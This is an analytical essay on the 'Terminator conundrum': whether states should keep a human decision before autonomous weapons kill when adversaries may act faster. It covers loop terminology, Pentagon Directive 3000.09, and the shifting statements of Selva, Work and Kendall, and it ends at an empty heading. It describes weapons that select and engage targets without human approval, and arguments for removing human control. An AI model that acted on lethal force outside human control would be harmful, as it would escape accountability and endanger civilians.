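# The Terminator Conundrum: Human Control of Weapons Against Faster Adversaries

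## Weapons that fire with and without a human decision

The Terminator conundrum is the problem facing a country that requires a human decision before its weapons kill. It may be slower than an enemy that has dropped this requirement, and it then has to choose between keeping the rule and matching the enemy's speed. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, named the problem in January 2016. At the time, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work was saying that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, while hinting that a less scrupulous competitor might force it to reconsider. Delegating lethal authority means letting a machine make the decision to kill, rather than having it help a person decide.

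Much of the argument since then has been about what a "human decision" covers. Weapons already search, follow targets, steer themselves and in some cases open fire without human help. People who disagree about autonomous weapons often have different machines in mind.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a weapon and its crew sense something, decide what to do about it and act. Three phrases describe a person's relation to that cycle.

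A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each target or attack before it fires. With the Javelin, for example, an anti-tank missile that soldiers fire from the shoulder, the gunner picks out a tank through a thermal sight, locks the missile's seeker onto the image and pulls the trigger. The missile then flies itself to the tank while the gunner takes cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) classes "fire and forget" missiles of this sort as human in the loop. The term applies because the gunner chose the tank before firing, and it doesn't require a person to control the missile until impact.

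A weapon with a human on the loop can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. US warships have carried one such weapon, the Phalanx, since 1980. It is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. In its automatic mode it searches the sky, sorts incoming objects by speed and course, and shoots at those that threaten the ship, while a sailor at a console can order it to cease fire. The gun is effective out to about a mile. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in five or six seconds, which is too little time for anyone to reliably study a screen and approve each burst.

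With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack after activation or can stop it. One example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that doubles as a bomb. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles until it detects a working radar, then dives into that radar. The crew never picks the particular radar. The Harpy could do this in the early 1990s, long before modern AI, because a radar's transmissions reveal its position. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an analysis on a national security law website, the Harpy was arguably a fully autonomous weapon even then.

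The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on who uses it and how. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision to attack, which puts the human in the loop. An engineer who took apart a captured Altius might learn what it could do, but not what its owners let it do. The same problem arises in judging any rival's weapons.

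### Machines that already fire

Other navies put guns like the Phalanx on their ships, and the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile also has an automatic mode. American policy already allowed such weapons before Selva and Work spoke. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, permitted human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people when defending crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for human operators to handle.

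Few people object to a warship's defenses firing automatically at an incoming missile. The target is an object rather than a person, almost nothing harmless flies straight at a warship at that speed, and a crew stands by. Disagreement begins as these conditions cease to hold. The dispute is therefore about which decisions to delegate to machines, and where, rather than whether a machine may ever fire.

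Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. His evidence is a mistake he made in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised them to shoot, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that software comparing the sensor feeds might have flagged a contradiction, but he would still leave the decision with a person. A supporter of autonomy could draw the opposite lesson, since an experienced human with good information got it wrong. Both positions are compatible with keeping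 automatic defences such as the Phalanx.

### What the Pentagon counts as autonomous

The loop phrases come from academic and public debate. American officials work with a second vocabulary, defined in the glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive, but no new text appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

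The glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once switched on, can pick and attack its own targets with no "further intervention by an operator". This expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so a Phalanx in automatic mode, which has a human on the loop, and a Harpy, which does not, are both autonomous weapon systems. Even specialists use the term loosely. The Congressional Research Service, for example, equates the directive's definition with "human out of the loop" and treats supervised weapons as a contrasting class, a narrower usage than the glossary's.

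A semi-autonomous weapon system, such as the Javelin, engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Choosing what to attack is the only task reserved for the operator. The system may detect, identify and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target.

An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to strike within it, but a general class, such as every tank of a given model, does not qualify. Just Security describes a case that this wording leaves unsettled. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear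 whether the operator or the software selected those targets. The delay causes the problem, because the operator's decision was sound when made but out of date when the drones arrived.

US policy does not prohibit either kind of weapon. Its general standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot. Horowitz (2025) noted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist.

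### The kill chain

Military planners describe an attack as a kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The US Air Force's six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In an attack on a truck-mounted missile launcher, for example, a drone or satellite picks up something that might be a launcher (find). Further sensors confirm what it is and its exact location (fix). People or machines keep watch on it as it drives off (track). Commanders then choose a weapon, check the strike against the law of war and their own rules, and approve it (target). A crew fires (engage), and another look at the site shows whether the launcher still works (assess).

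With a human in the loop, a person decides whether to kill at the fourth step, after the machines have found and followed the target and before anything fires. An autonomous weapon carries out that step by itself. A person has still decided beforehand where to send the weapon, for how long and with what settings, and defenders of autonomy regard those decisions as human judgement too. But the person who launches a Harpy chooses an area and a kind of target, while a Javelin gunner chooses a particular tank.

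Automation in the earlier steps also changes the fourth. If software has merged the sensor feeds, identified the truck and put it at the top of a list, the officer who approves the strike is judging the software's output and may never see the truck except as a symbol. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that such software should be treated as a weapon system in its own right because it now helps determine when and what to strike. On that view, a drone with a human in the loop could be the last step in a process that is effectively autonomous. The Pentagon's definitions handle this case poorly because they focus on the weapon.

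### Boyd's loop and the value of acting first

The kill chain describes a single attack by one side. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown fighters in the Korean War, described combat as a contest in which each side repeats a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act.

In a dogfight, each pilot observes the other aircraft, orients himself by interpreting its movement in light of his training, expectations and position, decides on a manoeuvre, and acts. He then has to start again, because the move has changed what he sees. If one pilot completes this loop in two seconds and the other in three, then after six seconds the first has made three moves and the second two. Each of the second pilot's moves responded to a position his opponent had already left, and he falls further behind with every loop. Strategists call this getting inside the opponent's loop, and in theory it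 leaves the slower side confused as well as late.

Boyd put great weight on orientation, and in his theory acting quickly on a false picture is no advantage. People who use the OODA loop to argue for automation tend to leave this out.

A human in the loop makes the decision, which is the third step, and usually helps with the second, orientation. When a human is on the loop, the weapon carries out all four steps itself while the human supervises. The supervisor must observe the weapon, work out whether it is making a mistake, decide to stop it, and press the button. The veto works only if the supervisor finishes this cycle before the weapon finishes its own.

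Sadler (2016), then a US Navy captain, argued in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* that staying inside an adversary's decision loop requires machines that engage targets at ever greater speed, "which diminishes direct human control". This case for removing the person depends on the human decision taking up a large part of the cycle. If a force needs twenty minutes to find a launcher and ten seconds to approve the strike, dropping the approval saves almost no time. But ten seconds is too long when a missile is five seconds away.

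Sadler was writing in support of the Third Offset, a Pentagon effort that began in 2014 to regain a technological lead over China and Russia. Selva and Work were also speaking in the context of this effort. The name refers to two earlier times when the United States used technology to make up for a military disadvantage. It turned to tactical nuclear weapons in the 1950s to counter larger Soviet forces, and to precision-guided weapons and stealth from the 1970s, after the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear arms. By the 2010s China and Russia had precision weapons of their own. The Third Offset planned to respond by having people work with machines, and the only weapons among the five "building blocks" that Work listed were semi-autonomous. The 2017 budget proposal set aside $18 billion for the effort over five years, including $3 billion for human-machine teaming. Supporters often cited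 "freestyle" chess, in which a person with a computer could beat any opponent. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, so the analogy no longer supports their case.

### Three reasons for removing the human

Speed is one of three separate reasons that militaries give for taking the person out, and the other two often travel with it.

Jammed communications are another reason to let weapons fire without a human decision. A remote operator can approve an attack only while the radio link holds, and a capable enemy will try to break it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main attraction of lethal autonomous weapons is that they could operate where traditional systems lose contact. Jamming does not always remove the human decision, however. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, the drones could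 adjust their course and detonate on impact after losing the signal, but operators had still selected the final target groups on their screens, as Just Security recounts. A weapon that already has its target can finish the attack without a link, but the case is harder when it loses contact before anyone has chosen a target.

The third reason is a shortage of operators. Drones are cheap compared with trained people, and armies want one person to direct many. In 2015 the US Naval Postgraduate School showed that it could operate a swarm of up to 50 unmanned systems, and Anduril now advertises teams of drones under a single operator. If several dozen drones find targets in the same minute, one person cannot examine each target properly. Hiring more operators would solve this but cost more money.

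In battle, the three reasons for autonomy (jamming, staffing and speed) overlap. Sadler combines two of them in a single sentence, presenting autonomy as a way both to depend less on vulnerable radio links and to keep up with an adversary's accelerating decision loop. Speed would still be a problem even if every weapon had an unbreakable link and its own operator. The operator would need time to look and decide, and an enemy whose weapons skip that step would fire sooner. The Terminator conundrum concerns this remaining delay.

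## What Selva and Work said from 2015 to 2017

When Selva coined the phrase "Terminator conundrum" in January 2016, he was worried about not knowing what an intelligent weapon was going to do, rather than about delay. Work raised the worry about a faster enemy as a question that May, and journalists and analysts soon attached Selva's label to it. The two men's statements, read in order, don't amount to a single policy under which the United States would hold back only until an adversary stopped doing so, though people still quote them side by side as if they did.

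### Work's hypothesis, December 2015

On 14 December 2015 Work explained the Third Offset to a conference at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank he had once run. He began by saying that Russia and China had nearly caught up with the United States in guided weapons, and that the fighting in eastern Ukraine had shown how fast such a war could move. Ukrainian commanders reported that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes after they used their radios.

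Work wanted machines to help, but he said that "humans should be the only ones to decide when to use lethal force" (Work, 2015, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*). In his next sentence he made an exception for forces under attack at machine speed, which he wanted a machine to protect. His example was Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. It works out where each rocket will land and holds its fire if the rocket is heading for empty ground. Like Iron Dome, the other systems he mentioned do not pick out people to kill. They were software that fights back against a cyber-attack, and aircraft that learn to counter an unfamiliar radio signal during a mission instead of waiting for specialists to study it after the plane comes home.

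Earlier in the speech, Work had quoted Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, as saying that a fully robotic unit able to fight independently might soon exist. Near the end he reminded his audience of this and offered what he called a hypothesis, that authoritarian regimes "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they see people as the weak link and do not trust them. His evidence was that the Soviets had conceived their "reconnaissance strike complex", a scheme for linking sensors to precision weapons, as completely automated. This single Cold War precedent is weak evidence for a claim about authoritarian regimes in general.

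Work thought that Americans who had grown up with technology in a democracy would beat people who had grown up with it under an authoritarian government, even if the authoritarian side automated its forces. If such a government responded by letting its soldiers show more initiative, he expected that to benefit the United States too, because it would make the rival's armed forces more democratic. Defense One's news report on his December 2015 speech, *The Pentagon is Nervous about Russian and Chinese Killer Robots*, had a headline more anxious than anything Work had said about automated armies. He did say that adversaries' work on enhancing the human body "scares the crap out of us", and he foresaw a "big, big decision" for the United States about whether to follow its rivals in enhancing soldiers.

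He also used terms loosely. He described the weapons in his plan as semi-autonomous, but a few minutes later, when he listed the plan's parts, he called them "autonomous weapons".

### The vehicle's mind, January 2016

Selva spoke at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, on 21 January 2016. His interviewer, Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, asked whether the armed forces should put more effort into unmanned submarines and supply trucks. Selva replied that most "unmanned" vehicles have a pilot who sits somewhere else, but that engineers could already build truly autonomous ones for air, land and sea. He said this raised the question of whether the country was willing to have autonomous systems "that can launch on an enemy".

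He saw implications for ethics, the laws of war and what he called the "terminator conundrum". In the transcript, Brookings' *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), he explained the phrase by asking what happens when such a machine can kill and has artificial intelligence. Supposing that anyone could build a vehicle with a mind, he asked, "How are we going to know what's in the vehicle's mind". He also asked how people would document its intelligence or know with certainty what it was going to do. He thought building the vehicle was fairly simple compared with those problems.

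Nothing in this passage depends on an enemy, because a weapon that behaves unpredictably is a problem for its owner even if no other country has one. When O'Hanlon pressed him, Selva called for a national and international debate on whether "as humans we want to cross that line". He described speed as a benefit of software that advises commanders. He expected artificial intelligence to make warfare faster and more predictable by sorting through data about an opponent, and he said he was leaving none of the decisions to the machine "at this instant".

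O'Hanlon then made a good objection by asking whether the line had already been crossed. A smart sea mine detonates when it detects a certain sound, and designers had long proposed small munitions that would hover over a likely route of advance and attack anything that looked or sounded like a tank. Selva said that these weapons were "robotic, but not intelligent". In a hard-coded weapon, an engineer writes the target's signature into the program, so testers can establish precisely what the weapon will do. With artificial intelligence, a commander might instead tell a weapon to learn the signature itself and then use it to identify a target. Selva would go no further than that "at this point", and a person still had to decide whether to attack the target the weapon had identified.

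Whether he required a human decision therefore depended on how the weapon had come to recognise its target. He accepted mines, which kill without anyone approving the particular explosion. By the same reasoning he would presumably have accepted the Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, although it is an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition. A weapon that had learned to recognise tanks from examples would need a human decision, even if it made fewer mistakes than a hard-coded one.

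The reason became clear when Amy Kruse, chief technology officer at the defence company Cubic Global Defense, asked how the Pentagon could test learning systems. Selva said that the department tests its machines until they break, and that this would not work for learning software. He compared the problem to testing pilots. Once a year an examiner sat beside him in the cockpit, asked him questions about the aircraft, and then tried to make him break a rule he had just recited. Testers would need software that could similarly explain what it had learned, and as far as he knew nobody had built any. Selva joked that his knowledge of deep learning would fit in a thimble, and some of his description was off. He said that learning algorithms write their own code, but in deep learning they mostly adjust large sets of numbers inside code that people wrote. This makes his problem harder, because an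 engineer can read code line by line but cannot read the numbers in the same way.

Adversaries came up at two other points in the Brookings event. The last questioner asked whether any rival was close to the United States in the technologies discussed. Selva talked about Russian and Chinese efforts to keep American forces at a distance and did not mention autonomous weapons. Earlier, Colin Clark, a journalist at Breaking Defense, had asked about "boosted humans", soldiers with implants or powered armour. Selva wondered what adversaries might do with the technology and whether the United States could counter it. He asked "Who crosses it first?", meaning the line between ordinary and augmented people. Like Work a month earlier, he applied the idea of a race to augmenting soldiers.

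The two topics soon merged. Clark's Breaking Defense article, *The Terminator Conundrum*, opened with the line about who crosses first, under a headline about thinking weapons, though he explained that the words referred to electronics in human beings. In August, an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted left out that explanation. It gave the "who wants to cross it first" quotation as the meaning of the Terminator Conundrum and called it a question of combat effectiveness. Garamone's *Vice Chairman*, an article for the Pentagon's news service, reported Selva's remarks on remotely piloted vehicles under the heading "Always a Human in the Loop", which reads like a rule, although Selva had been describing the drones then in service.

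### A refusal and a question, March to May 2016

Work made his firmest statement on 30 March 2016, in a public interview with the columnist David Ignatius at *The Washington Post*. "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," he said, according to a report by the newspaper that the NZ Herald also carried. He said the only exception was for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare.

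Read narrowly, Work's exception does not contradict his refusal to delegate *lethal* authority. The exception concerned only authority, and software that blocks an intruder from a network or jams a radar does not normally kill anyone. Selva had made much the same allowance at Brookings, when he said that networks should be able to react to outside attackers and noted that he "didn't say allows us to react".

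But Work justified the exception by speed, and incoming missiles, like cyber warfare, can outpace human reactions. That is why he had cited Iron Dome in December. He never said where the exception stopped. If it covers everything that happens faster than people can react, it grows as enemy weapons get faster. The United States could then hand more and more decisions to machines without revising its stated policy.

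The idea of a conditional promise came from a remark Work made in the same interview. He said the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then "have to make decisions on how we best can compete". The news agency AFP reported in *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016) that Work had hinted that the Pentagon's plans could change if enemies with fewer qualms built machines that kill without human input. This is a fair inference by AFP, but a country can also compete with an automated enemy by jamming, deceiving or outnumbering it, not only by copying it. Work said that the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" the matter.

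Work put the problem more sharply in May 2016. Paul Scharre, who was then directing a programme on future warfare at CNAS, quotes him in *Ground Robotics*, a set of slides for a defence audience. Work asked how the United States would respond if "our competitors go to Terminators" while American machines were still only helping people, and the Terminators turned out to decide faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre gives the month but does not say where Work spoke. The likeliest occasion is a talk at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, on 2 May, although Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), which covered that talk, does not include the sentence. It does report Work assuring the audience that the Pentagon was not trying to build Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He said he thought more in terms of "Ironman", a machine that makes a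 person more powerful while the person stays in control.

Work's sentence expresses the conundrum as most people now understand it, but it also assumes that speed might win even when the decisions are bad. A force that makes bad decisions quickly may shoot its own troops, waste its missiles or attack decoys, and on Boyd's account of combat, speed doesn't help someone with a false picture of the battle. Work may have been right, particularly about missile defence, but he offered the idea as a possibility and followed it with a question.

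### Violators, August 2016

Selva returned to the subject at CSIS on 25 August 2016. He said his staff spent a lot of time checking whether new tools would "absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence on the enemy", and he called this "a fairly bright line that we are not willing to cross". According to Garamone (2016), the Pentagon's benchmark for the coming decades was that it would not build a system that took the decision to carry out a military operation away from human leaders, or a weapon wholly independent of human interaction. In a more worried remark from the talk, recorded in Scharre's slides, Selva said that bringing in new technology could take the department "dangerously close to that line".

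Selva had moved the boundary a little since January. He now said he meant a "wholly robotic system" that decides for itself, at the last moment, whether to kill, and not a cruise missile or a mine, which a person targets and releases and which then finds its target. At Brookings he had distinguished weapons by whether they had learned, but at CSIS he distinguished them by whether a person had aimed them. These tests can give different results. A missile that used learned software to recognise a ship an officer had selected would satisfy the second test but raise all the worries about unpredictable behaviour behind the first. The Harpy is hard to classify under the second test, since its crew releases it but never chooses the particular radar it attacks.

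He gave two different impressions of how close such weapons were. He said technologists had told the Pentagon that the capability was "a decade or so away", but also that a robotic system able to decide to cause harm already existed and was "not terribly good". Both can be true if he meant a mature version in the first statement and a crude one in the second.

Adversaries were now central to his account. *No. 2 U.S. Military Officer* (Washington Free Beacon, 2016), which has the longest published extracts from the talk, reports Selva saying it was not impossible that somebody would try to build a completely autonomous system. He wanted to examine what law and convention might restrain them, and he predicted that "there will be violators", just as states and armed groups went on pursuing chemical and biological weapons despite the rules against them. He still thought the rules were worth having,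 because without agreed limits nobody would have a baseline for telling whether a country was on its way to breaking them. He did not know what should happen to violators: "I think we have to have something, I don't know what the something is".

Selva's answer to an adversary who breaks the rules was to define the rules well enough to catch the breach. He did not say that the United States should break them too. But his phrase, which he had used to raise a question about the vehicle's mind, was coming to refer to an arms race. The Washington Examiner's *‘Terminator conundrum’*, on the CSIS talk, defined the conundrum as adversaries building autonomous weapons that make lethal targeting decisions. The same article covered a new report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, which called adversary use of autonomy "inevitable" and warned the department against focusing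 on American capabilities while neglecting those of others. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, publicly disagreed with Selva and Work that month and said that holding back would put the United States at a disadvantage. In slides compiled after these statements, Scharre used the title "The Terminator Dilemma" and asked whether the country could risk falling behind if autonomous weapons gave the enemy a decisive edge.

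Work maintained his position in 2016. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* reported that he told the Air Force Association's conference that year that the Third Offset aimed to enhance and speed up human control of forces, not replace it.

### Before the Senate, July 2017

On 18 July 2017 Selva appeared before senators considering him for a second term, and Senator Gary Peters of Michigan asked him almost the same question that Work had left unanswered. Peters said that the Pentagon did not allow a machine to take lethal action without a human operator in the decision loop, a common misreading of Directive 3000.09, which set a looser standard. He added that adversaries often did not share American moral concerns, cited reports that Russia wanted weapons with neural networks that could find and engage targets, and asked for Selva's thoughts.

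Selva predicted "a raucous debate in the Department" over whether to take humans out of the decision, and said he wanted to keep the restriction. He gave the Senate Armed Services Committee two reasons: "we take our values to war", and the law requires attacks to be proportionate and to discriminate between targets. He did not think robots should be "in charge of whether or not we take a human life". He said the United States would still have to address such technologies, and suggested that it defend itself by finding and exploiting their weaknesses. He ended with the fear he had begun with in 2016, of unleashing robots "that we do not know how to control".

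This answer is the clearest evidence of Selva's position, because he was asked about adversaries and did not make his answer conditional on what they did. He proposed responding to an enemy's autonomous weapons by learning how to beat them. He did say that everyone should "publicly" advocate keeping the ethical rules, which leaves open what he expected officials to argue in private.

Reporting on the hearing blurred what Selva said. Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva Says US Must Not Let Robots Decide Who Dies* (2017) described the raucous debate as already under way and wrote that Selva had called Kendall's argument about slow humans "very compelling". In the transcript, he used those words in answer to an earlier question about what the armed services were doing with robotics. He applied them to the speed and accuracy that artificial intelligence could bring to command and control, and to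 machines dealing with other machines "in space and cyberspace where speed is of the essence". He did not comment on Kendall or on killing in that answer.

### A hint without a trigger

Neither Selva nor Work said that the United States would let machines decide to kill only if its adversaries did so first, though their remarks are often summarized that way. Selva set no condition. Work said that the country would have decisions to make and asked how it would respond, and neither remark commits anyone to anything. American policy already permitted some autonomous weapons for defence whatever other countries did, so the summary is also wrong about the starting point.

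Work's remarks amount to a position usually called conditional restraint, in which a state keeps the human decision but may reconsider if adversaries gain by dropping it. There is a reasonable argument for this. If a country promises never to match its rivals, a rival that drops the human decision can expect to keep whatever advantage it wins. If the country drops the human decision early, as a precaution, it gives others a reason to do the same and may bring about the race it feared. Conditional restraint avoids both mistakes. It also suits officials who, like Work, do not know whether faster machines would win.

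Work said very little about what would lead the United States to reconsider. Suppose that China developed an armed drone boat that could open fire without permission. The United States might reconsider when it learned of the design, when the boat entered service, when it first killed someone, or only when such boats started winning battles. Work's question in May 2016 suggested the last of these, because he supposed that the Terminators had turned out to be faster. But he also supposed that their decisions might be bad, and left open whether speed alone would be enough.

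Neither Work nor Selva said who would judge whether the condition had been met. As with the Altius, outsiders might be unable to tell whether a weapon's owners let it fire without permission. Work recognised a version of this problem in May 2017, when he told an audience that "surprise is going to be endemic" because the United States would not see many of its rivals' advances until it fought them (Breaking Defense, 2017). If so, the United States would get proof that an adversary had gained by dropping the human decision only during a war, too late to start designing an equivalent. To match the enemy only when necessary, it would in practice have to build weapons that could fire without approval and keep that mode switched off. Selva's benchmark of August 2016 seems to forbid this, since it concerned what the Pentagon would *build*.

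The public record cannot show whether anyone was preparing such weapons. Work said in March 2016 that the Pentagon would "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage". At the 2017 hearing Selva declined to describe some current autonomy projects, particularly those for advanced air defence and for getting forces into defended areas, because doing so would expose American tools and opponents' vulnerabilities. Speed and jammed communications also make the case for autonomy strongest in those two fields.

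It is just as unclear which weapons the refusal covered. A few days after the hearing, Scharre (2017), in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*, pointed out that more than thirty countries had defensive systems with automatic modes, and that China had bought the Harpy and reportedly copied it. If owning a Harpy counted as delegating lethal authority, an American adversary had already done so before Selva or Work spoke about the subject.

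After leaving government, Work narrowed the kind of weapon he was ruling out. In October 2018, in remarks published on the CNAS website (Work 2018), he said that the military was not talking about Terminators, which would need general intelligence. It wanted narrow systems that could put together several courses of action for an assigned task and choose among them. For a drone sent to destroy the air defences in a valley, that could include choosing what to hit first, and he did not say whether a person would have to approve that choice.

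The following August, in an angry exchange with campaigners for a ban, Work said that an unsupervised weapon that chose its own targets without human direction did not exist, and that there was "absolutely no evidence" that the United States would use one. The Harpy makes the first claim doubtful. Scharre classes it as fully autonomous, and the claim holds only if choosing the area to search counts as human direction. If Work had the same kind of unsupervised weapon in mind in 2016, his refusal to delegate lethal authority gave up very little.

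His own fears in that exchange were different, according to Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’* (2019). He described a nuclear command system that would launch when certain parameters were met, and a Chinese command centre in which software concluded that the Americans were about to attack and recommended striking first. In the second case a human officer could still give the order, and the danger would come from the officer's trust in the software's analysis. His 2016 refusal had not addressed that stage of the process.

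Work was still asking about speed three years after his question about Terminators. In September 2019 Hot Air's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019) excerpted a magazine article on missiles that would fly at a mile per second. The article quoted Work asking, of war at machine speed, "at what point is the human an impediment?", though he had still not named that point. The article also described a very fast recognition system that identified objects correctly only 58 per cent of the time.

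## The case for removing the human where speed decides

Three months after Work asked about faster Terminators, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, suggested an answer. In August 2016 he told an Army conference in Williamsburg, Virginia, about an Israeli experiment he had seen, in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source by itself, then waited for a soldier to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," Kendall said, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). He expected other countries to do it, and thought the United States would be at a "fundamental disadvantage" if it did not.

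The argument behind his warning is that when a fight goes to whoever acts first, the side that waits for a person to decide will lose. Training can shorten the time a person needs to decide but can't eliminate it, and machines keep getting faster at everything else, so that side's disadvantage grows.

A human delay matters more when the machines are faster. Suppose, for illustration, that two tanks each take ten seconds to detect a shot, find the shooter and aim, and one then waits three seconds for its gunner. They fire after ten and thirteen seconds, and luck or thicker armour could easily outweigh the difference. If better software cuts the machine's part to one second for both, they fire after one second and four. The gunner's delay hasn't changed, but his tank now takes four times as long as its opponent to fire.

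The conclusion follows from the premises, but two of them are open to question. The argument covers "some" fights, and only evidence can show how many. The minimum time a human needs is also much more fixed for a reflex than for a judgement. A gunner needs a certain minimum time to react to a warning light, but the time he spends working out whether a shot came from a house full of people depends on how carefully his commanders want him to look.

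Kendall was talking partly about the time such care takes. He said American forces tried hard not to kill civilians, that some adversaries would not, and that an enemy who worried less about civilians would decide faster. But an enemy can get that advantage with human gunners, by letting them fire at anything suspicious. The United States could not match it by automating the decision to fire unless it also set the software to check less. After the speech, a Pentagon spokesman said Kendall had never suggested changing American policy or values, and had only pointed out that American care might put the country at a disadvantage.

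Army leaders who spoke after him defended this caution. General David Perkins, head of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, said that an artillery shell is already autonomous once it leaves the gun, and nobody can call it back if a school bus drives into its path. The Army therefore works out beforehand where civilians are likely to be, how far a shell might miss and when crews may fire. Perkins thought the same lengthy process could work for much more autonomous weapons. If he was right, people can do much of their judging before a fight starts, and the choice between speed and judgement is less stark than in the tank example. But rules made in advance work well only while the battle stays roughly as their makers expected.

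Kendall was less certain than his warning sounds. He doubted Work's belief that people with machines would make better decisions than machines alone, but said Work might be right, though he did not know for how long. He also cited an example that counts against automation, in which an image-recognition program mistook a baby with a toothbrush for a boy with a baseball bat.

### Kendall as Air Force Secretary and afterwards

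By December 2023 Kendall was Secretary of the Air Force and had become blunter. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he told the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting of American defence officials and executives, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He said people could supervise the machine but would lose if they tried to intervene.

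The sailor at a Phalanx console is there to order a cease-fire if the gun makes a mistake. Kendall's supervisor can also stop the weapon, but would lose the fight by doing so. He can still do useful things outside the fight, such as deciding when to switch the weapon on or noticing afterwards that it has been shooting at the wrong targets.

Kendall wanted accountability to serve some of the purposes that the human decision serves now. At the same forum he named two lethal mistakes AI could make: failing to engage a target it should have, and engaging civilians or its own side. He said in Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023) that the law punishes people, not machines, so the task was to find a way to hold people responsible for what the AI did. In July 2024 he was still asking whether the responsible person should be the user, the designer,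 the tester or someone in the chain of command.

In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, an excerpt from his book on lethal autonomy, Kendall (2026) argues that everyone from the designers to the political leaders should have a legal duty to make sure that autonomous weapons obey the law of war. He suggests that one designated official might certify a weapon, much as regulators certify that an aircraft is fit to fly, and that machines should perhaps be held to a higher standard than soldiers for sparing civilians.

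On 2 May 2024 Kendall also spent an hour over California in an F-16 that the Air Force had modified so that software could fly it. The software and a human pilot in another F-16 chased each other in a circle, each trying to get into position to launch a missile. Defense One (2024) reported that the software was roughly even with the pilot, who had 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. Kendall concluded that the software would have beaten a less experienced pilot.

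The flight is good evidence that software can handle a fighter in close combat, and the software has had more than two years to improve since then. It is much weaker evidence about the decision to kill, because the exercise involved only one other aircraft and everyone knew it was the opponent. The draw with a veteran pilot also doesn't support the speed argument, since a machine should beat any human pilot if its reactions decide the fight.

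While in office, Kendall did not ask for a change of policy. After the flight, he said there would always be human oversight when weapons are used (Fortune, 2024). Two months later, in Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024), he said that the United States would keep "meaningful human control". But he saw "gray space" in how certain a force must be, before it fires, that something is a threat and that civilians will not die. A force that accepts less certainty can gain time without removing the human. He expected adversaries to relax their constraints more as the fighting got harder.

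In July 2026, by then out of office, he went much further, telling a meeting at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, that once AI is better than a person at "deciding who to kill", people should let it decide. According to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), he added that they must first be confident of this, and that the machine needs to start out better than a human at his best. The Defense Science Board set a similar condition in a 2016 study, quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, which urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, but only with trust that the systems would work and would not have "high-regret, unintended consequences".

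Kendall's 2026 claim is based on accuracy, so it would hold even where speed did not matter, as with a sniper who has hours to decide. The speed argument does not depend on accuracy, and Work had supposed that the Terminators' decisions might be bad. Evidence that software reacts quickly therefore does not show that it picks the right people.

His evidence for AI's accuracy was thin. He said it was easy to imagine AI being perfect on a rifle range, where a soldier must decide whether to shoot at pop-up targets. But the range's designers have already decided which figures are hostile, and none of the figures tries to surrender. He also said that many Americans would rather have their car stopped by a robot than by a police officer, because programmers can instruct the robot never to shoot. That example doesn't show that a robot can accurately decide whom to kill, because this robot would never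 have to make that decision.

### Ninety seconds

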